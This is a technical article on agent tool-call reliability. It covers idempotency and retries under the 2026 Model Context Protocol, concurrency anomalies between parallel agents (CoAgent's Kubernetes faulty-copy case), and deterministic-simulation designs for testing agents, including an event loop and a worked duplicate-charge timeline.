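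A handle from the server is safer if creating it has no other effect. The current specification's example is a shop with a `create_basket` tool. If the reply is lost, the client creates another basket and the first one stays empty. If the shop also accepted only one payment per basket, the basket's identifier would serve as an idempotency key for the payment.

Even a client that has the handle can't always tell from the task's status whether the work finished. Under the November rules, a cancelled task keeps the status "cancelled" even if the work continues and finishes, so a customer could be charged by a task marked "cancelled". The server may also delete a task once its agreed lifetime has passed, whether or not the work is done.

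### What changed in July 2026

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, moved tasks into an optional extension called *Tasks*. A server must not send a task's handle until a query for that task would succeed, and clients should save handles to disk so that the handles survive a crash. If a job finishes before a cancellation takes effect, its status can now be "completed", which makes the new rule more informative than the old one. But the server still creates the task's identifier, and it doesn't have to stop the work when the client cancels.

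The extension also dropped the request that listed a client's tasks. Previously, a client that had lost a handle could search the list for a task it didn't recognise, though the standard entries showed a status and times but not the tool or its arguments. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the redesign explains that many servers can't reliably identify which tasks belong to which caller, so a list might expose one caller's tasks to another.

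Another change affects ordinary calls. Earlier versions let a client reconnect after a broken connection and collect the messages it had missed. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes, this option is gone, and the client must send the call again as a new request with a new identifier. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server must treat the broken connection as a cancellation, but it only "should" stop work on the call. If the call charges a customer and the charge has already gone through, a client that follows the rule will charge the customer again unless the tool protects against repeats. The rule may be meant to settle only how a client repeats a call, not whether it should, but it makes no exception for tools that are unsafe to repeat.

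The July revision doesn't add an idempotency key. It makes each request independent of earlier ones, but this doesn't "make side effects safe to retry", according to a paper on the Agentic AI Foundation site. In their March 2026 roadmap for the Model Context Protocol, the maintainers had listed retries after temporary failures as a gap in tasks. A draft of the protocol's next revision contains only minor changes, none about retries, tasks or keys.

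### What real tools declare

Trofimov and Novikov counted the hints in use on 27 July 2026, the day before the new revision. They asked all 9,234 remote servers in the protocol's official registry for their lists of tools, without calling any tool. About half (4,838) listed at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

Of the tools, 74.0% had at least one hint and 61.7% had all four. A single publisher raised both shares, because it supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four hints on every one.

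| Share of tools | All 98,291 | Without the largest publisher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |

The figures without that publisher are a better guide to what an agent would find on a typical server. Even among these tools, a hint may carry no information, because whether a tool is destructive matters only if it can write. Only 11.7% of the remaining tools were marked as able to write and also had a destructive hint. The paper doesn't report how many of the tools that write were marked idempotent, which a developer would need to know to write a retry rule.

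The census covers only servers that responded, and it measures declarations rather than behaviour. A payment tool without hints may still reject duplicates internally, but a client that relies on hints can't detect that.

### Eight ways for effects to go wrong

Duplicates are one of several problems that better declarations could prevent. Trofimov and Novikov identify eight, which they call anomalies, by comparing what happened in the outside world with the information available to the runtime and how the task ended. They group the anomalies by cause: an unknown outcome, the structure of the task, or contact with someone outside the task.

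| Cause | Anomaly | Example | What the tool would have to declare or offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown outcome | Duplicated effect | The confirmation of a payment gets lost, and the agent pays the invoice again | A key that identifies the operation |
| Unknown outcome | Missing effect | The agent assumes that a payment worked and completes the order, but the payment never ran | A reliable status query |
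| Unknown outcome | Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a payment that never ran | A status query, or a refund that first checks for the payment |
| Task structure | Residue | The agent abandons a trip but can't cancel a non-refundable flight | A cancellation that works, or a way to hold the booking back |
| Task structure | Premature effect | A job offer goes out before the approval, which is then denied | A preview, or a provisional action that expires |
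| Task structure | Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that another branch of the task reserved and then released | Stable identifiers that show which actions depend on the room |
| Outside contact | Conflicting effects | Two coding agents publish incompatible changes to the same file | The shared resource, and a rule for ordering changes to it |
| Outside contact | Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Control over who sees the offer before it is final |

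The three anomalies with an unknown outcome match the three things an agent can do without finding out more: repeat the action, assume it worked, or try to undo it. If an agent refunds a 100-dollar charge after a timeout and the charge never ran, the shop loses 100 dollars, even though the refund may look cautious. An agent that drops the task without undoing anything may leave residue.

Residue can appear even when every call succeeds. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. The total is 100 euros over budget, so the agent cancels the trip, but the flight is non-refundable. If both tools had offered a price quote without booking, the agent could have added up the cost first.

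A declaration can help prevent anomalies only if the runtime or model uses it. To prevent some anomalies, tools must also cooperate, for example when an order needs two irreversible actions and only one succeeds. A declaration also can't undo what a supplier has already done in response to an offer.

The protocol's hints don't fully provide any of the capabilities in the table. The idempotent hint provides part of what is needed to guard against duplicates, and tasks provide some of the evidence needed to guard against duplicated and missing effects. Trofimov and Novikov conjecture that every loss of control their model can represent has one of the three causes, but they haven't proved it. They also leave out false declarations, such as a tool that claims to be reversible and isn't.

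### Declarations in a test environment

If a simulated tool declares nothing about repeating a call, a test can't show whether an agent reads such declarations and obeys them. If the declarations are all complete and accurate, the agent looks better than it would with many real tools. Duplicates fell sharply in Limbo's test with keys on every write, but that test measured something close to the best case.

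A designer could give the same tool accurate declarations in some runs, false ones in others and none in the rest, without changing how the tool behaves. If an agent repeats a timed-out charge equally often whether the declaration permits or forbids it, the agent is probably ignoring the declaration. The grader should penalize an agent for trusting a false declaration only if the agent had a reason to doubt it, such as a warning that the server is untrusted. The log should also record what the model received, since a client can use the declarations without passing them to the model.

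The mix in the census, where about half of the tools have no hints, is a starting point. But the census counts available tools rather than the calls agents make, and popular payment tools may be better documented than average.

No single source sets out everything a simulated tool should declare about repeats, but most of the fields below have a precedent.

| Field | Example for `charge_customer` | Where it comes from |
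| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat safety | Safe only with the same key | The protocol's idempotent hint; the answer "only with the same key" is an addition |
| Key argument | `idempotency_key`, required from the first attempt | Trofimov and Novikov; Limbo's tools that accept keys |
| Key retention | 24 hours | Stripe's documentation; the protocol has no field for it |
| Read-back operation | `list_charges` | Trofimov and Novikov, as a status query; Limbo |
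| Read-back lag | Up to 2 minutes | Limbo's tool descriptions |
| Bound on processing time | No charge takes effect more than 5 minutes after the request | Li's proof, as the limit that makes an empty list conclusive; Limbo's tools don't declare one |
| Compensating action | `refund_charge`, which first checks that the charge exists | Trofimov and Novikov |

Each field should also allow "unknown", because many real services don't publish these details. The retention field can follow the protocol's advice on baskets, which is to state a basket's lifetime in the tool's description, where the model can see it, and to return an explicit expiry error once the basket has expired. The compensating action needs its own entry for repeat safety, since a refund can time out too.

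The environment should store the declared values separately from the rules the tool follows. Normally the two match, so if the description gives idempotency keys a 24-hour lifetime, they expire after 24 hours on the virtual clock. To test whether an agent trusts the description too much, a designer can make the keys expire after one hour and leave the description unchanged.

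## Two agents acting on one cluster at the same time

Two agents can together cause an error even when every tool call succeeds, every reply arrives and each agent does its own task correctly. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded such a case on a live Kubernetes cluster in *CoAgent*. Kubernetes is software that runs services across a group of machines, called a cluster. Each service has a deployment, an entry that names the packaged program (the image) to run.

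### The copy that kept the faulty image

A bad update had left three services, including one called `geo`, running a faulty image. A repair agent had to find every affected deployment and restore the correct image. At the same time, a release agent had to prepare a trial version of `geo` that would later receive a small share of live traffic. To do this, it had to read `geo`'s current image and create a new deployment, `geo-canary`, with that image.

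| Time | Action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 4.5 s | The repair agent lists the deployments | It finds three to fix |
| 4.5 s | The release agent reads `geo`'s image | It gets the faulty image |
| 6.1 s | The release agent creates `geo-canary` | The copy has the faulty image and isn't among the three to fix |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent fixes the three services | `geo` is correct, but the copy is still faulty |

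Both agents reported success. The copy triggered no alarm because it wasn't running yet, so the fault would have appeared only when live traffic reached it.

### Six possible orders

The case is easier to analyse if each agent takes only two steps. The repair agent lists, then fixes what it listed. The release agent reads, then creates a copy of what it read. Each agent's steps stay in order, so there are 4! / (2! × 2!) = 6 interleavings.

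| Order of steps | Image the copy starts with | On the repair agent's list? | Copy at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List, fix, read, create | Correct | No | Correct |
| Read, create, list, fix | Faulty | Yes | Correct |
| List, read, create, fix (the recorded run) | Faulty | No | Faulty |
| List, read, fix, create | Faulty | No | Faulty |
| Read, list, create, fix | Faulty | No | Faulty |
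| Read, list, fix, create | Faulty | No | Faulty |

The copy ends up faulty exactly when the read comes before the fix and the list comes before the creation. The first two rows are the serial orders, in which one agent finishes before the other starts, and only these avoid the error. A benchmark that runs agents one after another therefore cannot reveal it, however often it repeats the task.

In the four bad orders, both agents look at the cluster before either changes it. That is likely when two agents start together, because each usually looks first and then thinks for several seconds before acting.

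This two-step version simplifies the run by treating the three repairs as one step and leaving out later checks. In the recorded run, the repair agent listed the deployments again at the end and saw the new copy, but judged it to be outside the incident. Lyu and colleagues write that no stronger model would have acted differently, but a model that took its task to cover every deployment with the faulty image could have fixed the copy at that point. This wouldn't solve the general problem, since the release agent could also create its copy just after the final check.

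### What counts as a correct result

A simultaneous run is serializable if it gives the same result as running the agents one after another in some order. Lyu and colleagues require that each agent see what it would have seen at its place in that order, and that the final state match the one that order would produce.

Testing every order is slow, so database engineers look at operations on the same object and work out which agent must come first. There are three kinds of dependency:

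- **Read-from:** one agent reads a value that another wrote, so the writer comes first.
- **Write-order:** two agents write to the same object, so the one that wrote first comes first.
- **Antidependency:** one agent reads a value that another later changes. The reader comes first, because it saw the old value.

A run is serializable if these requirements don't form a loop. In the recorded run, two antidependencies form one. The release agent read `geo`'s image before the repair agent changed it, so the release agent must come first. But the repair agent listed the deployments before the release agent added one, which requires the repair agent to come first.

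Serializable database transactions alone don't prevent this. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that the database orders the operations submitted to it, but the facts behind an agent's decision may change while the agent is still reasoning.

### Why the standard methods are costly for agents

Databases have two classic ways to guarantee serializability. One is two-phase locking, in which an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and keeps them until it has finished. Several agents can hold a shared lock on the same object, but an agent can't write to the object until no other agent holds a lock on it.

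When Lyu and colleagues repeated the faulty-copy case with locking, the release agent couldn't create its copy because the repair agent had locked the list of deployments. The repair agent couldn't fix `geo` because the release agent had locked it for reading. The agents were deadlocked, each waiting for the other, so the system cancelled the release agent's work and made it start again. The result was correct, but the run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents ran one after another.

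In optimistic concurrency control, agents work without locks and keep their writes in a private buffer. Before an agent's writes take effect, the system checks whether any data the agent read has since changed. If so, the agent discards its work and starts again. In the same case, the release agent had first read the whole cluster, so all three repairs conflicted with its reads. The agent threw away about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

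Both methods suit database transactions, which usually last milliseconds. An agent may think for minutes, so it holds its locks for minutes or loses minutes of work when it restarts. Agents also read broadly, for example by searching a whole code repository, and each extra read is another possible conflict. Many of their actions can't be buffered, because an agent can't see whether a change to a cluster worked until the change has been made there. Locking has a similar problem when it cancels an agent whose changes are already live.

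Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the same problem at Cursor, which makes coding tools. Agents there used a lock to coordinate through a shared file. They held the lock too long or failed to release it, so twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three.

However, the cost depends heavily on the workload. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) found that one form of optimistic control increased token use by about 8% on one workload and made no clear difference on others. Locking multiplied costs by at most 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan models an operation as one read, one period of generation and one write, so a retry probably wastes much less than restarting a whole task.

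### Notifying the agent instead of stopping it

CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues propose, relies on the model to judge whether a conflict matters and to repair only what it affects. It sits between the agents and their tools and works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent gives each a fixed rank. The final result should be the same as if they had run one after another in that order.
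2. When an agent reads something, it gets a version that includes changes by lower-ranked agents but not by higher-ranked ones.
3. Writes normally take effect at once. If a lower-ranked agent's write arrives too late, CoAgent uses undo steps prepared in advance to put the writes in the right order.
4. If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notification with the new value to the higher-ranked agent's prompt.
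5. The notified agent decides whether its plan depended on the old value, and if so, corrects the affected actions.

The ranks prevent agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other y to half of x. If each reacts to every change by the other, the numbers keep shrinking. With fixed ranks, the first agent sets x to 4 and ignores later changes to y. The second may at first set y to 4, using the old x, but when notified that x changed, it corrects y to 2 and stops. Running the agents one at a time in rank order gives the same result.

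In the faulty-copy case, the repair agent had the lower rank. When it fixed `geo`, the release agent received a notification, read the image again and corrected its copy with a single call. The copy was corrected 6.4 seconds after the fix, and neither agent had to stop or start over.

Lyu and colleagues then compared the methods on ten pairs of tasks, five from a simulated office and five from a live cluster, and ran each pair ten times. The agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Speed and token use are relative to running the agents one after another.

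| Method | Time in the faulty-copy case | Copy correct? | Average speed, ten pairs | Average token use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One after another | 50.2 s | Yes | 1× | 1× |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | About 1.5× | About 1× |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Yes | 1.04× | Substantially higher |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Yes | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes | 1.4× | 1.15× |

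Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended in a state that could have resulted from running the two agents one after the other, in either order. Locking caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and optimistic control caused 0.95 restarts. CoAgent's success rate was about 5% below that of running the agents serially.

These figures don't measure how often parallel agents fail in ordinary use. The original benchmarks contain independent tasks, so the researchers wrote a second task for each pair to create a conflict. They also built all the methods they compared, and a different version of locking or optimistic control might do better.

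### What the guarantee depends on

Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's runs are serializable under three assumptions. First, every agent would succeed if the agents ran one at a time, in any order. Second, agents act only through registered tools that declare everything they read and write, and each agent handles every notification before its next action. Third, a notified agent correctly judges what the change affects and repairs exactly that.

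The third assumption failed in five of the 100 trials, when an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a real run will be correct. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer of these mistakes, but they tested only one model on these pairs.

The second assumption rules out ordinary command lines, because a command doesn't declare what it will read or change. CoAgent therefore has a separate agent that builds suitable tools when the others need them. Over 71 cluster tasks, this agent built 25 tools. Twelve of them could make changes, and all 12 had a working undo step. CoAgent delays actions that have no undo step, such as payments and emails, until all lower-ranked agents have finished.

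*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* supports CoAgent's premise that many conflicts are harmless. For example, a routine audit note may change a record's version number without affecting whether the agent's action is safe. The study tested checks that can block a write when the data behind it has changed. On a scripted set of harmless changes, a check that compared version numbers blocked 80% of the writes. A check of the safety condition itself blocked none, but it missed all five additional hazards that the condition didn't cover. CoAgent doesn't need such conditions written in advance, but it depends on the model's judgement.

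That study also found a risk in letting the model supply the version number. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen. If the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, an unsafe write could pass. No unsafe writes passed in the same tests when the runtime stored the number instead.

### How many failures are really about timing?

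Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers of multi-agent systems should prioritize concurrency control. In their view, many failures that look like poor communication come from agents reading and changing shared data at the same time. In one example, a coding agent reads a file and writes a program that calls a function in it, while another agent renames the function. Both agents do their own work correctly, but the program no longer runs.

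They also describe lost updates, in which two agents read the same version of a file, both change it, and the second to save overwrites the first agent's changes. Khan reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, starting from a problem reported to the project.

The examples show that the problem is real, but there is weaker evidence of how common it is. Yang and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the failures in a benchmark called Silo-Bench to concurrency. In these failures, agents submitted answers too early (37.2%) or failed to agree (29.9%), but agents that take turns can also make both mistakes. A better test would run the same agents on the same tasks both one after another and at the same time, as Lyu and colleagues did. Yang and colleagues call for benchmarks that vary how often agents compete for the same data. They limit their claim to agents that share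 changeable data and acknowledge that they discuss the trade-offs only qualitatively.

Yang and colleagues reject the objection that better models will sort out conflicts by themselves, arguing that with enough agents, conflicts become almost certain however good the model is. The faulty-copy case partly supports them, since a more careful model might have caught that copy but couldn't have seen a change that hadn't happened yet.

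### Can separate workspaces avoid the problem?

A more practical objection is that developers can give each agent its own copy of the data, or divide the work so that agents don't touch the same things. The evidence for this is fairly good for code. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tested a system in which a manager assigns tasks to agents with separate copies of a code repository, then merges their work. The table shows scores in per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

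| Setup | Reproducing research papers | Writing software libraries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Several agents, one workspace, divided files | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| Several agents, separate workspaces | 63.3 | 59.1 |

Dividing the files helped on only one of the two benchmarks, while separate workspaces helped on both. But separate workspaces cost about twice as much as a single agent on the first benchmark and four times as much on the second, and they took longer on both. The agents worked in parallel, but the system still had to merge and test their changes one at a time.

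In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each added a feature to the same software in separate workspaces, and the benchmark merged the results. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. Letting the agents exchange messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate; changes that merge cleanly can still rest on incompatible assumptions.

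The difference may come from how the two systems combine work. In Geng and Neubig's system, a manager assigns a task only once the work it depends on is finished, and an agent whose changes conflict gets the latest code and fixes the conflict. In CooperBench, neither agent can see the other's code. Newer models may also coordinate better than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from 2025.

Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor also ended up dividing the work and giving each agent its own copy of the code. Hundreds of agents could then work on one project, but the company accepted a small, steady rate of errors because requiring every change to be fully correct had slowed the whole system down. Accepting errors is reasonable for code that somebody will test before release, but not for payments or a live cluster, where a mistake can do harm immediately.

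Lyu and colleagues argue that much of what agents work on, including production databases and running clusters, can't be copied and merged, but this is too broad for databases. The system in *Chronos* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a private version of data spread across several databases and a file system, then makes all of that agent's changes visible together. Queries take 1.12 to 1.75 times as long with the system as without it. It doesn't copy running services.

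Dividing the tasks would not necessarily keep the faulty image out of the new deployment, and neither would giving each agent its own copy of the cluster, even if the whole cluster could be copied. The tasks were already divided, since the repair agent changed only existing deployments and the release agent only added a new one. With separate copies of the cluster, the release agent would still have read the faulty image, and the repair agent would still not have seen the new deployment. A merge that checked only for overlapping changes would find none and accept both sets of changes. To catch the error, the merge would also have to check what each agent had read, as optimistic control does.

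## What a concurrency model for a test environment must contain

The faulty copy that Lyu and colleagues recorded appears in four of the six possible orders of the agents' steps. A late commit causes a duplicate only if it comes after the agent has checked. To test for such errors reliably, an environment must control when each event happens. Database engineers do this for whole clusters of machines, and much of their method works for agents' tools.

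### How FoundationDB tests a cluster in one process

FoundationDB is a database that spreads its data over many machines. Its developers built a simulator before they built the database (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, *FoundationDB*, 2021). The simulator runs the real database code for every machine in the cluster in one single-threaded process, so only one thing happens at a time. The code gets the time, random numbers, files and network connections only through an interface, which passes these requests to the operating system in production and to the simulator in tests.

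The simulator keeps a queue of future events. It takes the earliest one, moves the clock to that event's time, runs the code that handles it, and adds any resulting events to the queue. If a machine sends a message at 10 seconds and the simulator draws a delay of 40 milliseconds, the message arrives at 10.04 seconds. Every draw comes from a seeded random-number generator, and the same seed produces the same delays, crashes and order of events, so a developer can replay a rare bug as often as necessary.

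Simulated delays can vary as much as delays on a real network and still be the same in every replay, so a simulation can be deterministic and have realistic timing. The simulator can't measure how fast the database is on real hardware, so the developers test that separately every night, according to FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing*. Simulated time usually passes about ten times as fast as real time, because the clock jumps over periods when nothing happens. This lets the team run tens of thousands of simulations a night.

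The simulator makes machines, racks and whole data centres fail, and it delays or cuts network connections. The database code also contains places where the simulator can trigger unusual but permitted behaviour, such as an error from an operation that usually succeeds. The developers keep the fault rate moderate, because a cluster that fails constantly reaches only a few kinds of state. They can also mark a condition in the code, such as a full buffer, and count how many runs reached it. *FoundationDB* explains that when the count is low, they add faults or workloads that make the condition more common.

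One overlooked call to the computer's own clock can make the simulation unrepeatable. Notes on Will Wilson's 2014 talk *Testing Distributed Systems with Deterministic Simulation* describe how his team checks for this by running some simulations twice with the same inputs and comparing the final states of the random-number generators. A difference proves that something wasn't deterministic, but the check can miss some nondeterminism.

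*Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* (Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2008) describes CHESS, a tool by Microsoft researchers for testing programs whose threads share memory. CHESS controls the order of events without modelling time. It runs one thread at a time, chooses which thread continues at each point where they coordinate, and saves its choices. It then repeats the test with different choices. One test had passed for months before it failed in a nightly run, and ordinary repeats couldn't reproduce the failure. CHESS found a deadlock in just over twenty seconds, after trying 6,737 interleavings of the threads, and could then replay it immediately.

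CHESS lets a timer go off at any point because the programs it tests rarely depend on exact times, but agents' tasks often do. If a service guarantees that a charge takes effect within five minutes, a test that delayed it for an hour would unfairly fail an agent that relied on the guarantee. An environment for agents therefore needs a clock like FoundationDB's as well as control over the order of events.

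### Time, and the four moments of a write

The first component is an event queue with a virtual clock. If two events are scheduled for the same time, a fixed rule or a seeded draw decides which comes first. The harness's timeouts and waits between retries must use this clock too, or a real 30-second timeout could expire while only one simulated second has passed. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) applies the same rule to another kind of software agent, whose code must never use the computer's clock, sleep functions or random numbers directly.

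The environment also needs a rule for how much simulated time the model's thinking takes, such as Gaia2's measured generation time or a token clock.

A write has four separate moments: the harness sends the request, the service carries it out, reads begin to show the result, and the reply reaches the harness. A simulated tool that combines them into one can't produce the following failures.

| Failure | Sent | Takes effect | Visible to reads | Acknowledged |
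| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost request | Yes | Never | Never | Never |
| Lost acknowledgement | Yes | Before the timeout | After it takes effect | Never |
| Late commit | Yes | After the timeout | Later still | Too late or never |
| Out-of-date read-back | Yes | Before the agent checks | After the agent checks | At any time or never |
| Redelivery | Once | Twice | After each effect | As an ordinary success |

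The order of the last three moments can vary. A service that queues work may acknowledge a request before carrying it out. In FoundationDB, a write counts as committed once the log servers have stored it, and the servers that answer reads apply it slightly later.

The delivery rule determines how many copies of each request arrive, when they arrive, and whether each reply gets back. These settings need to be separate so that the environment can lose either a request or only its reply.

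### Simultaneous calls, other actors and atomicity

A single agent can create a race. As *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) notes, a model may request several tool calls in one response and make the same calls one by one in the next. The environment should give calls from one response the same sending time but separate delivery delays, unless the harness runs them in sequence.

Khan shows that ToolNode, the part of the LangGraph agent library that runs tool calls, can produce effects in a different order from the one the model requested. Khan's remedy holds each effect back until all earlier calls in the response have finished. If three calls finish after 5, 2 and 3 seconds, all three effects are released at 5 seconds, in the requested order. This works only if the effect can be held back, so calls to a payment service that charges the customer as soon as it receives the request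 must run sequentially.

Other actors can be scripts, simulated customers or other agents. Their changes should often depend on what the agent has done rather than on elapsed time. Suppose a script changes an appointment's location after 60 seconds. A fast agent may finish before the change, and a slow one may read only the new location, so neither has to deal with outdated information. If the script instead waits until the agent has read the old location, both agents have to deal with it.

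Agents should also receive copies of the state, never the live objects. *DynaSchedBench* (2026), which tests agents on scheduling, gives them a read-only snapshot at each decision so that they can't alter the clock or the simulated world by accident.

The concurrency model must also state which of each tool's steps are atomic, meaning that no other operation can run between them. For example, if a file-editing tool reads a file and then writes it back as separate steps, it can overwrite a change made in between (a lost update). *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that, among the coding agents it examined, only Claude Code's own write tool compares versions before overwriting.

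A single database command can also have a gap between checking data and acting on it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* tested a command meant to delete a file's record only if nothing referred to it. The command refused when a reference already existed. But when another program was adding a reference at the same time, the command deleted the record in all 100 trials, because it checked a snapshot from before the reference was saved. Making both programs lock the same record first prevented every unsafe deletion. A simulated tool should therefore split its work into separate events wherever the real tool has a gap, regardless of how the tool is described.

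### The event loop

These components fit into a short loop. `TURN` means the model is ready to act, and `EFFECT` means the service carries out a request.

```
while the queue is not empty:
    event = remove the earliest event
    clock = event.time

    TURN(agent):
        response = query the model with what has reached this agent
        for each call in response:
            add SEND(call) at clock + thinking_time(response)

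    SEND(call):
        add TIMEOUT(call) at clock + time_limit
        for each copy that the network delivers:
            add EFFECT(call) at clock + delay

    EFFECT(call):
        if the call has no key, or its key is new:
            run the tool and record any change in the ledger
            add VISIBLE(change) at clock + read_lag
        if the reply survives:
            add REPLY(call) at clock + return_delay

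    VISIBLE(change):
        let reads return this change from now on

    REPLY(call) or TIMEOUT(call), if the call is still open:
        close the call and add the result to the agent's prompt
        if the agent has no other open calls:
            add TURN(agent) at clock

    OTHER(actor):
        apply the actor's change and record it in the ledger

grade the ledger and the final state
```

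When the environment receives a call with an idempotency key it has already seen, it returns the stored reply. A tool with a gap needs several `EFFECT` events instead of one. A response without tool calls adds nothing to the queue, so the agent stops, but the loop continues until no requests are pending.

The loop also works with several agents, even though it queries one model at a time. Suppose agent A starts a turn at 10 seconds and thinks for 5, and agent B changes a record at 12 seconds. A's decision can depend only on what A had received by 10 seconds, so the loop can generate A's response before processing B's change. A's request then goes out at 15 seconds and runs against the changed record.

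### One timed-out charge, step by step

Suppose the shop's agent charges a customer 100 dollars without an idempotency key. Each response takes 5 simulated seconds, the harness waits 30 seconds for a reply, and the list of charges lags by 2 minutes. Messages normally take one second in each direction, but the first charge takes effect after 90 seconds.

| Time | Event | What the agent learns | Charges in the ledger |
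| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | The agent's first turn begins | The task | 0 |
| 5 s | The harness sends the first charge | Nothing | 0 |
| 35 s | The call times out | "Request timed out" | 0 |
| 40 s | The harness sends a request for the list of charges | Nothing | 0 |
| 42 s | The list arrives | No charge found | 0 |
| 47 s | The harness sends a second charge | Nothing | 0 |
| 48 s | The second charge takes effect | Nothing | 1 |
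| 49 s | The reply to the second charge arrives | "Success" | 1 |
| 54 s | The agent reports that it has finished | Nothing | 1 |
| 95 s | The first charge takes effect | Nothing | 2 |
| 96 s | The reply to the first charge arrives, but the call is closed | Nothing | 2 |
| 168 s | The second charge appears in the list | Nothing | 2 |
| 215 s | The first charge appears in the list | Nothing | 2 |

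A grader that ran as soon as the agent finished would find one charge and pass the run. Even a list with no lag wouldn't have helped, because no charge had taken effect when the service answered the lookup at 41 seconds. If both requests had used the same key, the ledger would still show one charge. The simulation covers more than three and a half minutes, but the only real waiting is for the model's four responses.

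### Replay fixes the world, not the agent

The same seed gives two runs the same world, but the agent may make different calls in each. Researchers can remove this variation by saving the model's responses and replaying them. *Chronicle* (2026) replayed its recorded runs 20 times with identical results and no calls to a model. The benchmark's model responses were simulated, so this shows that the replay mechanism works, but not that a live model would give the same responses again. Recorded responses help researchers find bugs in the harness or tools. To measure how an agent behaves, researchers need several new runs in each world.

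When they compare two agents, both should face the same delays and faults. A single stream of random numbers can't ensure this. If one agent makes an extra lookup before charging the customer, the lookup uses up a number, and every later call gets a different delay. The environment should instead compute each draw from a description of the event:

u = hash(seed, task, operation, attempt, purpose)

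delay = F⁻¹(u)

The hash gives a number u between 0 and 1, and F⁻¹ converts it into a delay. If u is 0.9, for example, 90% of calls have a shorter delay. "Purpose" separates the draw for the request's delay from the draw for its reply. "Attempt" gives each retry a new draw, so a retry can succeed where the first call failed.

"Operation" is harder to define. Step numbers no longer match between agents when one takes an extra step, and a hash of the arguments changes when a model rewords a description. The tool's name and the record it acts on are more stable identifiers. The designer can also tie the fault to a required action, as Li does with the second charge in a billing task.

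Some existing tests match faults across the systems they compare. *ContinuityBench* (2026), which tests switching between model providers in the middle of a conversation, has both systems read the same fixed file, which sets the turn at which the provider fails in each of 150 conversations. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) computes a separate seed for each possible fault from the task, step, attempt and other details. One of those details is the recovery method under test, so two methods can still get different faults at the same step. Leaving the method out of the seed would match the faults more closely.

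Matching makes comparisons more precise when the same worlds are difficult for both agents. If A and B are the two agents' scores in one world, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is zero when the worlds are independent but usually positive when they are matched, so researchers need fewer runs with matched worlds to detect the same difference. The remaining variation comes from the agents' own randomness and from worlds that suit one agent better than the other.

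### Too many orders to test

Two agents that take 20 steps each can interleave those steps in C(40, 20) = 137,846,528,820 ways. At one cent per run, testing every order would cost about 1.4 billion dollars. CHESS tried 6,737 interleavings in twenty seconds without a language model. Language models respond slowly, and at one minute per run, the same number of interleavings would take more than four days.

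Many orders are equivalent, so designers can test one order from each equivalent group. Two reads give the same results in either order, and so do two writes to unrelated records. Yang and colleagues distinguish the environment's state, which any agent can change, from an agent's own state, such as its prompt, which other agents can't change directly. Designers never need to reorder steps that involve only an agent's own state. If only five of each agent's 20 steps can conflict with the other agent's steps, at most C(10, 5) = 252 groups remain.

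*Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (2026) proves a similar result for programs that check something and then act on it. If another program's change doesn't interact with any step between the check and the action, it has the same effect anywhere in that gap, so one test is enough. The proof fails if a step in the gap depends on the change in some other way, for example by reading the time. This matters on a virtual clock, where an agent that checks the time may act differently if a change comes a minute later.

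CHESS also limits how often the scheduler interrupts a thread that could have continued. Musuvathi and colleagues reproduced very serious bugs with just two interruptions. Two agents with 20 steps each have only 762 possible orders with at most two interruptions. The recorded order in the faulty-copy case needs one, because the release agent takes its two steps between the repair agent's list and its fix. This limit can miss errors that need more interruptions, whereas grouping equivalent orders misses none if the groups are correct.

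Random sampling can work better than the total suggests, but it depends on where the dangerous steps are. Suppose an error occurs only if agent B's write falls between agent A's 10th and 11th steps. If the write is B's j-th step, the number of orders that cause the error is

C(9 + j, 10) × C(30 − j, 10)

If it is B's 10th step, about 12% of all orders cause the error, and 35 random orders have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If it is B's first step, only about one order in 6,900 causes the error, because B would have to start late. A sampler that picks all orders with equal probability would rarely pick one of these.

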